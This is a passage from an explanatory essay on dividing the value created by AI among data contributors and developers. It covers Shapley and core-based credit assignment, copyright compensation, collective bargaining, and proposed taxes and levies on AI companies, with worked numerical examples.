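The gap can be larger still. Return to the analyst, OpenAI and the archive, and suppose that the model needs a certain fraction of the million articles to work and gains nothing from more. No single writer then makes any difference, so payment by marginal product gives all of them zero. The Shapley value gives them a share that depends on the fraction needed:

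| Articles needed | All writers together | OpenAI | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 37.8 | 59.8 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 25.0 | 55.0 |
| 90% | 50.4 | 5.8 | 43.8 |

In the middle row, OpenAI arrives before half the writers have arrived in 50% of the orders, and OpenAI and the analyst both do in 25%. In those orders, a writer completes the group and gets the credit. The writers therefore receive half of the 20 that needs only OpenAI and the archive, and a quarter of the 40 that needs everyone, for a total of 10 + 10 = 20.

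If the figures are in euros, each writer's share is two thousandths of a cent. A share this small could still be paid, since a million reports would bring each writer €20. But if there were twice as many writers and the model still needed half of them, each share would halve, even though every article would be as good as before. A writer who claims to deserve exactly this amount faces the same difficulty as the highly paid worker in the fable.

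Several parts of Behrle's argument apply less easily to AI. He expects many of the groups that workers depend on to share aims, as the employees of a power company do, but most people whose writing ended up in training data had no common purpose, least of all building a model. Behrle argues that even an unorganised group can deserve credit, just as most people blame polluters for harm they cause only together. The analogy is reasonable, but polluters at least know roughly what kind of harm they are contributing to, while someone who answered a plumbing question online in 2009 could not have known about ChatGPT.

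He also distinguishes labour from demand, since having preferences isn't a basis for economic desert. Articles and code are clearly labour. A record of which search results people clicked looks more like evidence of what they wanted, although it may be just as useful to a developer. In his view, the dead have no claim on current output, so their contributions don't reduce what living people deserve. Even if a model learned a great deal from Victor Hugo, its developer would not deserve less for that reason.

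It is also not enough to say that AI companies depend on society. Behrle points out that the rule of law enables everyone's contribution, so it is hard to see why it should count in favour of one worker over another. His argument depends on an asymmetry, which he finds in the case of lithium miners. Without lithium there would be no batteries, and an Apple product manager's work would lose its value, but employers pay each miner separately, for the small difference that miner makes. Writers are in a similar position when their articles are worth little separately but a great deal to a developer in bulk. A common language is more like the rule of law, because developers and writers both use it.

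Mulligan has suggested a final defence of unequal pay, which is to divide any surplus in proportion to individual contributions, however small. Behrle replies with a case in which 99 builders each account for 0.001% of the house's effect and the last for 0.1%. Together they account for less than 0.2%, but a proportional division would give the last builder half of the surplus. Similarly, if a developer set aside a fixed sum for writers and divided it in proportion to each article's measured effect, one writer might receive half the fund because of a difference too small for any reader to notice.

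## Paying to keep contributors willing to take part

An AI developer that wants good journalism next year has a reason to pay for journalism now, even if nobody can say what each journalist produced or deserves. On this view, payment should keep contributors working together and keep new work coming. The payment only has to be large enough to make taking part worthwhile, so Behrle's point that a worker's marginal product depends on other people is not an objection to this view.

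Some contributors already seem to be leaving. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that traffic to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell significantly after chatbots such as ChatGPT appeared. It also cites a field experiment in which Google's AI summaries diverted readers from the publishers whose work they summarised.

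### The core of the worked example

A division in the core gives no coalition a reason to leave, because each receives at least what it could produce alone. For the analyst (W), the developer (M) and the newspaper (D), the shares must add up to 100 and meet these minimums:

| Coalition | Minimum total share |
|---|---|
| W | 40 |
| M | 0 |
| D | 0 |
| W and M | 40 |
| W and D | 40 |
| M and D | 20 |

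The analyst needs at least 40, and OpenAI and Le Monde need at least 20 between them, so the analyst's share can range from 40 to 80. OpenAI and Le Monde can each receive anything from 0 to 60. Each party's upper limit equals the value that would be lost if that party left. If OpenAI demanded 65, the analyst and Le Monde would have 35 left, less than the 40 they could make without OpenAI.

The Shapley value gives 53.3 to the analyst and 23.3 each to OpenAI and Le Monde, which lies inside this range. This is always true when, as here, each player adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. But the core also includes lopsided divisions, such as 40 for the analyst, 60 for OpenAI and nothing for Le Monde. Le Monde is as indispensable as OpenAI in this case, but it has no better option because it makes nothing alone and neither of the others could earn more with Le Monde alone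 than it already receives.

The Shapley value and the core conflict when contributors can replace each other. If a second newspaper holds a copy of Le Monde's archive, each newspaper's Shapley value is about 6.7, but the analyst, OpenAI and one newspaper could drop the other newspaper and keep the 6.7 it would have received. Every division in the core therefore gives both newspapers nothing. If they negotiated as one seller, they could again receive up to 60 together. Publishers' share in the core can thus depend more on how they organise than on what they wrote.

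### When every division leaves some group short

Sometimes the core is empty. Suppose a chatbot's answer is worth €100 and draws on three newspapers, any two of which would have been enough. Each pair could produce the €100 without the third newspaper, so each pair must receive at least €100. Payments to the three pairs would then add up to at least €300. That sum counts each newspaper twice, so the newspapers would need at least €150 in total, which is more than the answer is worth.

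The *least core* makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. In this case, it gives each newspaper €33.33. Every pair then receives €66.67, which is €33.33 less than it could produce, and any other division would leave some pair even further short. In general, the least core finds the smallest number *ε* for which shares exist that add up to the full value and satisfy, for every coalition *S*,

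total share of *S* ≥ *v*(*S*) − *ε*

*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, by Keegan Harris, Siddharth Prasad and Asher Trockman, uses this method to credit creators whose work a model reads while composing an answer. The method is hard to apply because there are so many coalitions. Ten web pages form about a thousand, but 32 form more than four billion. Testing each one takes two calls to a language model, one to answer the question using only the pages in that coalition and one to grade the answer.

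Their algorithm searches for the coalitions that matter without testing every possible coalition. It starts with a short list and finds the division with the smallest shortfall for the coalitions on it. It then looks for a coalition that this division leaves with a larger shortfall, adds it to the list and recalculates, stopping when it finds no more.

With the three newspapers, the list might start with only the pair A and B, and the algorithm might give them €50 each. It then finds that A and C would receive only €50 together, though they could have produced €100, so it adds that pair to the list. Giving A everything satisfies both pairs, but leaves B and C with nothing. The algorithm therefore adds B and C as a third pair and gives each newspaper €33.33.

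Harris, Prasad and Trockman tested this on questions that came with 10 or 32 documents. Some documents contained the full answer, others contained part of it, and the rest were irrelevant or misleading. A coalition was worth 1 if Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly from its documents and 0 if not. An earlier method, which tests coalitions at random and calculates the division once at the end, used 8,192 model calls per question. On one set of 32-document questions, the new algorithm, also searching at random, left similar shortfalls after a median of about 2,200 calls. Across the tests, the new algorithm with random search needed 3 to 17 times fewer calls than the earlier method.

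Asking a language model to suggest which coalitions might have shortfalls reduced the median number of calls to between 64 and 145, but usually left larger shortfalls. The earlier method gave some credit to 72% of the irrelevant documents, while model-guided search gave credit to 2% or less. However, model-guided search also gave no credit to up to 47% of the documents that contained the full answer. A publisher might reasonably care more about those missed documents than about the number of calls.

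On the 32-document questions from the existing dataset, both random methods left the worst-off 1% of tested coalitions short by at least about 64% of the answer's value. Much of this shortfall is probably unavoidable. If three documents each contain the full answer, each could produce the whole value alone, so even the best possible division leaves each two-thirds short.

Errors in estimating value can also have a large effect. Suppose 16 of 32 sources are enough to answer a question when used together, and the grader wrongly rates the other 16 as enough too. The grader misjudges only about one in 65,000 possible groups of sources, but the smallest achievable shortfall rises from zero to half the value.

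The calculation also doesn't fit the reason for using it, which is to keep contributors from leaving. It counts only the creators as players and assumes that any coalition of them can use the model for free. Real newspapers can't produce a chatbot's answer by themselves, although they might license their articles to another AI company. If the developer were also a player, and three newspapers each had the full answer, the developer would receive everything in the core, because it could do without any one of them. Under the least core among the creators alone, each newspaper receives a third of whatever sum the developer decides to share. That may well be a better result for journalism, but it doesn't follow from the newspapers' power to leave.

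### Many equally stable divisions

Even the least core usually contains more than one division. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) shows how much the choice among them can matter. Its example has four useful players, who add 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors, who add 5 each. The group earns a bonus of 60 if all four useful players are present without a distractor. All six players together therefore make 50, while the useful four alone would make 100. An outdated article might work like a distractor, since it is better than nothing but spoils an otherwise excellent answer.

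| Player | Shapley value | Least core, as the solver returned it | Least core, smallest sum of squares | Least core, nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, adds 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful, adds 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful, adds 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful, adds 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Distractor | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |

All three least-core divisions have the same largest shortfall, 30, because each gives the four useful players 70 when they could make 100 on their own. But the fourth player's share ranges from 17.5 to 44, and in the solver's division two identical distractors receive 5 and −25 only because of how the software searched. The *nucleolus* avoids such arbitrary differences by minimising the largest shortfall, then the next largest, and so on until only one division remains.

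Kera and colleagues want to explain how models behave, so negative credit is useful to them. A payment scheme could hardly charge a newspaper for making a chatbot's answers worse, and Harris, Prasad and Trockman allow only shares of zero or more. They choose among the remaining divisions by minimising the sum of the squared shares, which favours more equal shares.

That rule gives the analyst 40 and OpenAI and Le Monde 30 each. The nucleolus gives them 60, 20 and 20. Both divisions are in the core, so wanting to keep everyone involved is not a reason to prefer one over the other. The choice changes the analyst's share by 20 and has to be justified on other grounds, such as equality or a fair split of the gains.

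### A powerful buyer and original work

Paying contributors enough to keep them from leaving does not ensure that they do their best work. A newspaper might accept a low licence fee for its existing archive, because the articles are already written, and then send fewer reporters to investigate housing.

Dai and colleagues examine this problem under the two legal rules that dominate the copyright debate. If developers can train on anything for free, creators receive nothing for that use and have less reason to create. Requiring permission would give creators strong individual rights, but Dai and colleagues argue that these would also fail, because a developer with few rivals can set the price. Critics of requiring permission usually object that a developer could never negotiate with millions of creators, but the pricing problem would remain even if every negotiation succeeded.

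In a simplified case, suppose each unit of reporting effort is worth €10 to a developer, and *e* units cost a newspaper *e*²/2 euros. The tenth unit costs about €10, so 10 units would maximize their combined gain. But the developer does better by offering only €5 a unit. The newspaper then supplies 5 units, and the developer keeps €25. If it offered €8, it would get 8 units but keep only €16. It would have to pay the higher price for every unit, including the 5 it could have bought at €5 each.

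Developers prefer representative data, and conventional work reflects trends found in many other people's work. Dai and colleagues find that the most original creators therefore face the largest markdown, which they call the *originality penalty*. The markdown is measured against the payment that would induce the socially best effort, so an original writer could earn more than a conventional one and still suffer the penalty. For example, if the best payments were €10 for the original writer and €4 for the conventional one, but the market paid €5 and €3, the original writer would lose half and the conventional writer a quarter. This is surprising because scarcity normally raises a price. The developer's power over prices causes the underpayment, and the overlap between creators' work determines how it is distributed among them.

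The problem can grow over time. As models improve, people rely on them more when writing, and their work becomes more alike. Developers then train on this more uniform material, and their models get worse. In Dai and colleagues' model, this can happen even with a constant supply of new human work.

One proposal is an intermediary that bargains with the developer for all the creators and divides the proceeds according to each creator's contribution to the total social gain, with weights inspired by the Aumann–Shapley value. Payments have a fixed part and a part that rises with effort. In the simplified case, the intermediary could pay the newspaper €10 a unit, less a fixed €30. The newspaper would supply 10 units and receive €70. After its costs of €50, it would keep €20, compared with €12.50 before. If the developer paid the intermediary the same €70, it would keep €30 of the €100 of value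 and also gain.

The €10 rate motivates the extra reporting. The fixed part only divides the gain, and any amount from €25 to €37.50 would leave both sides at least as well off as before. Incentives therefore determine the rate, while the fixed part can be set within that range by bargaining or by some principle of fairness.

The proposal assumes that the intermediary knows how much effort each creator makes and what that effort is worth, and that it acts in the creators' interest. Dai and colleagues accept that these assumptions make their design a benchmark rather than a finished policy. In practice, a writer could exaggerate the effort behind an article, and the intermediary's managers could favour its largest members.

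### Voluntary participation on a fixed budget

*Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies what a platform can achieve without knowing contributors' costs. The platform has a fixed budget and announces a payment rule. Each contributor then decides whether to join by comparing the payment with their private cost. The rule can depend on who joins and the combined value of their work, but not on their costs.

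They compare two ways of setting the payments. Under the marginal-contribution rule, a contributor *i* in the group *S* that has joined receives

budget × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)] ÷ *v*(*S*)

The other rule replaces the difference in brackets with *i*'s Shapley value within that group.

Suppose the budget is €100 and each of two newspapers would have to spend €30 to take part. Either is worth 60 alone, but they overlap, so together they are worth 80. Under the marginal-contribution rule, a newspaper that joins alone receives the full €100. If both join, each adds only 20 and receives €25, which doesn't cover its costs. One therefore stays out, and the platform gets 60, although its budget was enough to get 80. The Shapley rule pays each newspaper €50, so both join.

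The Shapley rule works better here but is less dependable in general. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a case in which participation never settles under that rule, because no matter who has joined, at least one contributor would gain by joining or leaving. This can happen even when every contributor's cost is small compared with the budget.

The marginal-contribution rule always has at least one stable outcome, provided that every contributor's cost is below the budget. If no contributor's cost exceeds a fraction *λ* of the budget, any stable outcome achieves at least

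(1 − *λ*) ÷ (2 − *λ*)

of the best value the budget could have bought. That is about 47% when *λ* is 10%, and it approaches 50% as individual costs become negligible. No rule that ignores costs and involves no randomness can guarantee more than half. The Shapley rule comes close to the same guarantee under a looser idea of stability, which describes where contributors end up on average if they keep adjusting to past results.

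These guarantees require diminishing returns, where each new contributor adds less as the group grows. That seems realistic for newspapers covering the same stories, but not for an analyst, a developer and a newspaper who need one another. The losses from removing each of them add up to 200, but together they produce only 100, so the marginal-contribution rule would pay out twice the budget. The method is better suited to dividing a fund among publishers than to dividing the price of a report among everyone who contributed to it.

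### Compensating lost profits

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, proposes compensating creators for lost profits instead of paying them for their contributions. Under his proposal in *How should we deal with copyright and AI?*, developers may train on any content without permission. If a creator's business then suffers, the creator can claim the difference between the profits it would have made if the AI had not existed and the profits it actually makes. Gans argues that this would restore creators' incentives to what they were before AI. According to Brinsa's *Involuntary Credit* (2026), Gans's October 2026 essay *Permission to Learn* renews the proposal with a minimum loss below which creators could not claim.

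The amount a contributor is owed can differ greatly from how much their work added. A newspaper whose archive greatly improved the analyst's report would receive nothing if it lost no readers because, for Gans, it has as much reason to keep publishing as before. Another newspaper whose articles added almost nothing could receive a large sum if its readers switched to ChatGPT. This will seem backwards to someone who thinks people deserve to be paid for what they add.

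The proposal applies to models trained on so much material that each item has little value on its own and nobody can negotiate over it in advance. When a model relies on a small, identifiable body of work, Gans prefers ordinary copyright and negotiation. That approach could cover many of the articles a chatbot retrieves for a particular answer, the cases Harris, Prasad and Trockman study.

The economic model behind the proposal in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) also shows that restoring creators' old incentives leaves quality below the socially best level. In the model's simplest version, a creator who faces no AI chooses a quality of 0.25, while one who expects to lose a fifth of revenue to AI without compensation chooses 0.20. Full compensation brings quality back to 0.25, but the socially best level is at least 0.5, and higher still if good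 content makes training cheaper. Creators fall short partly because they don't capture all the value their work has for readers. Compensation for losses also doesn't reward them for how useful their work is to a model.

The most serious practical objection is that lost profits are hard to prove. A novelist whose income falls by €5,000 has to show what they would have earned without AI, even though tastes, competitors and the quality of their latest book may also have changed. If the expert evidence costs €8,000, the novelist will not bring the claim, even if it is sound. The model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone learns the extent of the harm once the AI is in use. Gans accepts that measurement would be imperfect and that smaller creators may struggle to collect, but he thinks the relevant question is whether the worst losses could be identified and compensated.

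Brinsa replies that the incentives depend on creators receiving the money. If valid claims cost too much to pursue, novelists cannot count on compensation when they decide whether to write, and developers have less reason to stop their models from reproducing books. Creators could also lose their claim over training and get nothing in return if a court allows unlicensed training before legislators create the right to compensation.

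Gans's model also has only one AI provider. Suppose a newspaper loses €10 million a year because its readers now use ChatGPT or a rival chatbot, and either one alone would have drawn away nearly all of those readers. Each company could truthfully say that the newspaper would have lost almost as much without its product. Someone would still have to divide the €10 million loss between the two companies.

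## Treating the human contribution as collective

A novelist who can't afford to prove lost profits alone could share the cost of an expert with thousands of others. Supporters of collective payment go further and would have AI companies pay creators as a group, or the public as a whole, without pricing each person's data.

The best argument for treating the human contribution as collective builds on Behrle's point that people can make a large difference together even if each makes almost none alone, as with the writers whose work makes up a training archive. Paying the group doesn't require anyone to divide its effect among its members.

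### Data as labour

Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Leonard Goff, Diego Jiménez-Hernández, Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl made an early version of this case in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018). Technology companies usually treat data as capital, a by-product of people's online activity that belongs to whoever collects it. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues proposed treating data as the product of people's labour and having companies pay the people who generate it, which would give those people a reason to supply more and better data. They also called for unions of data contributors, since a single user can't make a large platform negotiate.

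Philosophers can assess this proposal by asking what people ordinarily mean by labour. Calling an activity work usually implies that it takes effort, that it can reasonably take priority over other things, and that it deserves pay. Writing a newspaper article clearly qualifies. But few people would say that a professor who types a query into a search engine is working for the search company, even though the query and the click that follows help improve its product.

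Labour law offers a different test. Governments protect workers' right to organise largely because an employer can do without one worker more easily than the worker can do without a wage. Employment contracts also leave a lot to the employer's discretion. People who supply data are in a similar position, because a platform loses little when one user leaves, most people can't avoid online services, and the terms of service often let the platform reuse data for purposes nobody has thought of yet. By this test, even people who only click on search results should have some of the protections that workers have.

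This is a good argument for letting people bargain together, but not for any particular wage. Someone may receive nothing for their data because they have little bargaining power, but that doesn't mean the data were worth much.

### Bargaining as a group

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) make the case for collective bargaining by journalists, researchers and creative workers in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. In a competitive market, the price of a good tends towards the cost of supplying one more unit, and copying information costs almost nothing. Producers of information have therefore needed copyright, secrecy, public funding or market power to earn a return. The time and skill needed to draw useful conclusions from a mass of documents also helped them.

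AI makes that much easier. Vincent and colleagues expect the gains from public information to go increasingly to those with the most capital to act on it. They also fear that people will stop contributing to free software and open science if the benefits go mainly to private companies. They propose that trusted organisations represent large groups of producers and negotiate with AI companies over payment and permitted uses.

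The number of contributors matters, as the housing-report firm's archive shows. Suppose again that the archive holds a million articles, each by a different writer, and that output is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.2. With the full archive, the output is worth €100 million.

| Writers who withdraw | Output lost | Loss per withdrawing writer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €20 | €20 |
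| 500,000 | €12.9 million | €26 |
| 900,000 | €36.9 million | €41 |
| 1,000,000 | €100 million | €100 |

A larger union can threaten a larger loss per member. But the firm keeps 87% of its output even when half the writers leave, so the union needs nearly everyone. It would also have trouble keeping them from selling separately. Once 900,000 writers had withdrawn, the firm would gain about €126 by getting one article back, so every striking writer would have a reason to make their own deal.

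Withdrawing an article is also difficult once a developer has a copy. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) points out that creators are negotiating with companies that already hold their work. An effective strike would probably require a legal right to make developers delete the work and stop using models trained on it.

American antitrust law is another obstacle, because it generally prevents competing sellers from agreeing on prices. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to create a safe harbour, a rule confirming that this kind of joint bargaining is legal. RadicalxChange compares the safe harbour to the Capper–Volstead Act of 1922, which let farm cooperatives bargain together, and proposes sending stalled negotiations to binding arbitration.

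The idea has some official support. In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* advised Congress to consider letting rightsholders negotiate collectively without antitrust liability. But it advised Congress not to say when AI companies need a licence, and the administration believes that training on copyrighted material is lawful. If the courts agree, creators could gain the right to bargain collectively over work that developers may use without paying.

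Companies are unlikely to solve this problem voluntarily. In 2021, an internal memo at Anthropic proposed giving data producers equity in the models they helped train. According to RadicalxChange, no AI company has built such a scheme, because none can afford to pay for data while its competitors train on the same material for free.

### What the training data would cost to write

A union of creators would need some idea of how much to ask for. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. It assumes that people write 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.

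These deliberately low assumptions give a price of about $2.14 per thousand words, or $2.1 billion per trillion. At this price, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing.

Even so, for every model, writing the training text would have cost at least ten times as much as training. Kandpal and Raffel put the usual range at 10 to 1,000 times, with GPT-4 at about 300 times and DeepSeek-V3, an outlier, at about 6,000. Their training costs cover hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. The cost of writing the data also exceeded total annual revenue for three of the ten companies they compared. Since few companies could pay such sums in advance, Kandpal and Raffel suggest studying royalties instead.

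The estimate is a *replacement cost*, the cost of producing the data again. It shows that an enormous amount of human work went into the text, but it doesn't measure what the text contributed to the models. It assigns the same $4 to a 2,000-word page of spam as to a 2,000-word explanation that no other source provides. The ratio of the estimate to training costs can also rise because training becomes cheaper, even if the text stays the same.

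Replacement cost can even exceed the value of everything made with the data. Suppose the housing-report firm's million articles would cost €300 each to write, or €300 million in total, and its output is worth €100 million. If the firm had to commission articles at that price, it would do best to buy about 34,000 for about €10 million, rather than replace the whole archive. With its other inputs unchanged, it would still produce half of its original output.

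Another question is whether anyone still owes the writers for their work. A journalist may already have received a salary for an article, and Kandpal and Raffel discuss the objection that people regularly learn from free material without paying for it. A software engineer who earns a promotion by applying a blog post doesn't seem to owe the blogger a share of the raise. The comparison is fair for one post but less convincing when a company copies millions of posts to build a product that could replace their writers.

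### A tax on rent from the data commons

Vincent and colleagues (2025) doubted that taxes and regulation could replace bargaining. They argued that AI companies have political influence and that governments would struggle to coordinate across borders. Vincent (2026) proposed a tax that companies could reduce by licensing data, which would also encourage them to negotiate.

The tax falls on *rent*, income above what a company needs to keep its resources in their current use. Vincent wants to tax the rent that comes from the data commons, which for him includes Wikipedia, public-domain books, open-source code, public posts and records of what people click. In 2021, he and his colleagues suggested using a company's number of users as a rough measure of its dependence on such data. He now prefers to measure the capability of the company's AI systems, on the assumption that a highly capable system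 must have drawn heavily on the commons.

In his example, an AI system earns $10 billion a year in rent. The tax authority presumes that 50% of this came from the commons, so the taxable base is $5 billion. If the company can show that half of the data behind the system's capabilities came from licensed or other approved sources, the base falls to $2.5 billion. At a tax rate of 20%, for instance, the company's tax bill would fall from $1 billion to $500 million.

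To claim the reduction, a company would list its data sources, document how it acquired them and show how much it used each one. It would also run experiments to measure how changing the mixture of data affects the model's capabilities. Independent auditors would review the evidence, and public authorities would set the rules. A company that could account for all its data would owe close to nothing.

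Vincent avoids what he calls "fine-grained valuation" because he is mainly concerned with paying for past use. He thinks governments should tax dependence on collective data and distribute the money broadly until methods of valuing data improve. For future sales, he accepts that pricing individual items may sometimes make sense.

*Computing a Data Dividend* (Bax, 2019) proposes using the Shapley value to calculate payments for individual pieces of data, and the Owen value, an extension for players who belong to groups, to calculate payments for sets of data. Applying this to a language model would require far more information about individual items than Vincent's broad approach does.

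Schneier on Security's *The AI Dividend* gives two more reasons not to track individual contributions. Tracing which words influenced an answer would be invasive as well as difficult, and paying by the word would encourage people to produce "endless drivel", possibly with AI. It proposes instead that large technology companies finance a fund that pays every American the same amount. This is simple, but it pays even people who have contributed nothing. The essay argues that AI needs such varied data that everyone is valuable, which seems more plausible for the population as a whole than for each person.

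Vincent's plan still requires some measurement. An auditor who learns that licensed text made up half of the training data must decide whether it also accounts for half of the relevant capabilities. But judging the contributions of a few broad sources should be easier than judging those of millions of writers. Vincent suggests starting with rough grades of evidence and admits that attribution will always be imperfect.

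### Taxes on ability, equity and revenue

Mulligan supports his proposed tax with his Shapley-based argument that AI companies don't deserve all their income. The tax would apply to AI developers and to ordinary firms that use AI in production, so the housing-report firm might have to pay too. The amount would depend on how capable the AI system is.

A government can't observe how much someone is able to earn, so it taxes what they do earn, which makes extra work less rewarding. Mulligan argues that an AI system's ability is observable. Suppose a system is taxed €40 million a year based on its ability. If its owner uses it more and earns another €1 million, the tax stays the same and the owner keeps the full €1 million.

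In Mulligan's model, the tax would reduce the profits of relatively able and profitable systems to a common level. That could discourage companies from building better systems, though it may not discourage them from using the ones they already have. If a system that makes €100 million and one that makes €70 million would both leave the company €30 million after tax, the company gains nothing by paying to develop the stronger one.

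Senator Bernie Sanders would tax ownership instead. Under the plan described in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock. A company that paid by issuing new shares would have to double its total number of shares, which would halve each existing owner's stake. An independent seven-member commission would manage the shares and use the voting rights to block decisions it considered harmful.

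Sanders's office expects a $7 trillion fund to pay an annual dividend of 5%, which is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American. The payment depends on the companies distributing that much cash. If they spent their profits on new data centres instead, the fund would have to sell shares or pay less. Sanders justifies the tax by saying that AI comes from "the collective knowledge of humanity", but the dividend would go only to Americans. Vincent finds a global fund morally more attractive but considers linked national funds more realistic.

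Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes an EU levy on companies that sell access to models trained on publicly available content. They would pay a percentage of their EU revenue from that access, wherever they trained the models. Most of the money would go to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies, which already gather royalties for them. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media.

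In exchange, rightsholders would lose the right EU law now gives them to opt out of training on publicly available work. They could still put work behind a paywall and license it, and the levy would not affect agreements covering articles that a chatbot retrieves for a particular answer. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* explains that voluntary licences, unlike a levy, can't force the large commercial developers to take part. But a writer who objects to AI training at any price could refuse only by putting their work behind a paywall, and would lose readers by doing so.

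The proposals differ on nearly every point of design:

| Proposal | Who pays | Base | Who receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent's commons-rent tax | Companies that profit from highly capable AI | Presumed rent from common data, less a reduction for approved sources | National public funds or, ideally, a global one | Proposal in a June 2026 blog post |
| Mulligan's ability-indexed tax | Developers and other firms that use AI | The ability of the AI system | People and firms to whom the government redistributes the excess income | Academic proposal from 2026 |
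| Sanders's equity fund | AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales | 50% of their stock, once | Americans, through dividends and public spending | Bill text released in June 2026 |
| Open Future's levy | Companies selling access to models in the EU | A percentage of EU revenue from that access | Creators, rightsholders and institutions that maintain public knowledge | Discussion paper from November 2026 |

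None of the four is law. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, reported that the bill did not yet have a number and was unlikely to pass under Republican control. In August, Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, still described it as a proposal. Open Future submitted its paper to a European Commission consultation and did not draft legislation. Its proposal has some industry support, though, since the French AI company Mistral had already called for a European content levy.

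### Effects on investment

The most common objection to these taxes is that they would reduce investment. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues that higher taxes on capital income would weaken companies' incentives to build AI infrastructure while China is investing heavily. Companies would also have less money for research, on which American semiconductor firms spend about 17.7% of their revenue. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel (2026) warns that tax rates near 100% would push AI development offshore and bring in much less revenue than their supporters expect.

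How serious this is depends on what the government taxes. Suppose investors will put €100 million into a data centre only if they expect to get back at least €110 million. A project that returns €112 million makes a profit of €12 million, but only €2 million of that is rent. A 50% tax on the profit would leave the investors with €106 million, so they wouldn't invest, but they would still invest under a 50% tax on the rent, which would leave them with €111 million.

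Korinek and Lockwood (2026) apply the same principle in *Public finance in the age of AI*. According to the summary *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, they would leave the normal return on capital untaxed and heavily tax rent from things in fixed supply, such as land, radio spectrum and unique datasets. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, they warn that some reforms would be counterproductive until AI systems become far more autonomous.

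Vincent's tax fits this principle best, but rent is hard to identify. If only one AI company in four succeeds, investors need very large profits from that one to cover their losses on the other three. A tax authority that looked only at the successful company could mistake those profits for rent.

A one-time equity tax works differently, because it can't undo investments that companies have already made. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, defends such a tax and argues that its burden would fall mainly on shareholders. Their earlier article, *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), also proposes that the public own part of generative AI because the public's creations made the technology possible. But investors may not believe the tax will happen only once. If they expected to hand over half the equity in every future company, a €100 million investment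 would have to return €220 million instead of €110 million.

Open Future's levy would apply to revenue, so a company would owe it even in a year when it lost money. But developers would gain legal access to material they might otherwise have to license or leave out. For a small developer that can't negotiate with thousands of publishers, that access could be worth more than the levy.

### Choosing a rate

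Vincent calls his 50% a "starting placeholder" and says that policymakers "just need to pick some number". He notes that 50% also appears in Sanders's proposal. Vincent's figure is a share of rent, while Sanders's is a share of ownership, and neither comes from an estimate of what the public contributed.

Tax rates usually aren't based on measured contributions. Legislators don't set a 20% sales tax by calculating how much the government contributed to each sale. They could likewise set an AI tax by weighing the revenue it would raise against the investment it would discourage. That could justify the tax as good public policy, but it wouldn't show that AI companies owe 50% for the data. Supporting that claim would require at least rough evidence of how much of the value came from the commons.

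RadicalxChange describes one way to avoid guessing a model's value. A developer would name a price for its model and pay a regular fee based on that price, but would have to let someone else take over the model at that price. Someone would still have to choose the fee rate. A developer that named €1 billion for a model worth €5 billion would pay a lower fee but risk losing the model for €1 billion. However, the operator willing to pay most for a powerful model may be the one planning to use it most aggressively, so RadicalxChange would let only safety-approved operators take part.

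### Rightsholders and authors

A collective payment can still fail to reach the people who did the work. In December 2025, an Indian government department proposed charging AI developers a revenue-linked fee for training data. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* objects that the money would go only to registered rightsholders. Volunteers who write for Wikipedia would probably receive nothing, and a journalist whose newspaper owns the copyright would depend on the newspaper to pass on some of the money. Private licensing has the same problem. Most of the major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined paid the original creators nothing.

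Open Future tries to prevent this by reserving part of the creators' money for authors and performers and giving them a right to it that they cannot waive. Otherwise, a publisher could require writers to sign the right away. The paper does not set the size of the shares. For example, if the levy took €1 from a €20 subscription, 70 cents of that went to creators and rightsholders, and half of the 70 cents was reserved for authors, the authors would get 35 cents.

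A publisher might still recover some of that money. If it normally pays a freelancer €300 for an article and expects the fund to pay the writer another €20, it could offer €280 for the next one. Writers who can sell to other newspapers could refuse, but those with few alternatives might end up no better off. People who answered questions on internet forums have no fee to cut, but many wrote under pseudonyms and will never register with a collecting society. They are more likely to benefit from money given to libraries and open knowledge projects, or from a dividend paid to everyone.

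## How the choice of players and value measure changes the shares

A collecting society that pays out a fund for creators has to decide whether to count a newspaper and its journalists as one claimant or several hundred. In a Shapley calculation, that decision can change the total they receive as well as how they divide it. The calculation requires a list of players and a value for every coalition, and the four axioms don't specify either one. Two people who accept all the axioms can therefore arrive at different shares for the same housing report if they describe it differently.

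### Splitting an archive

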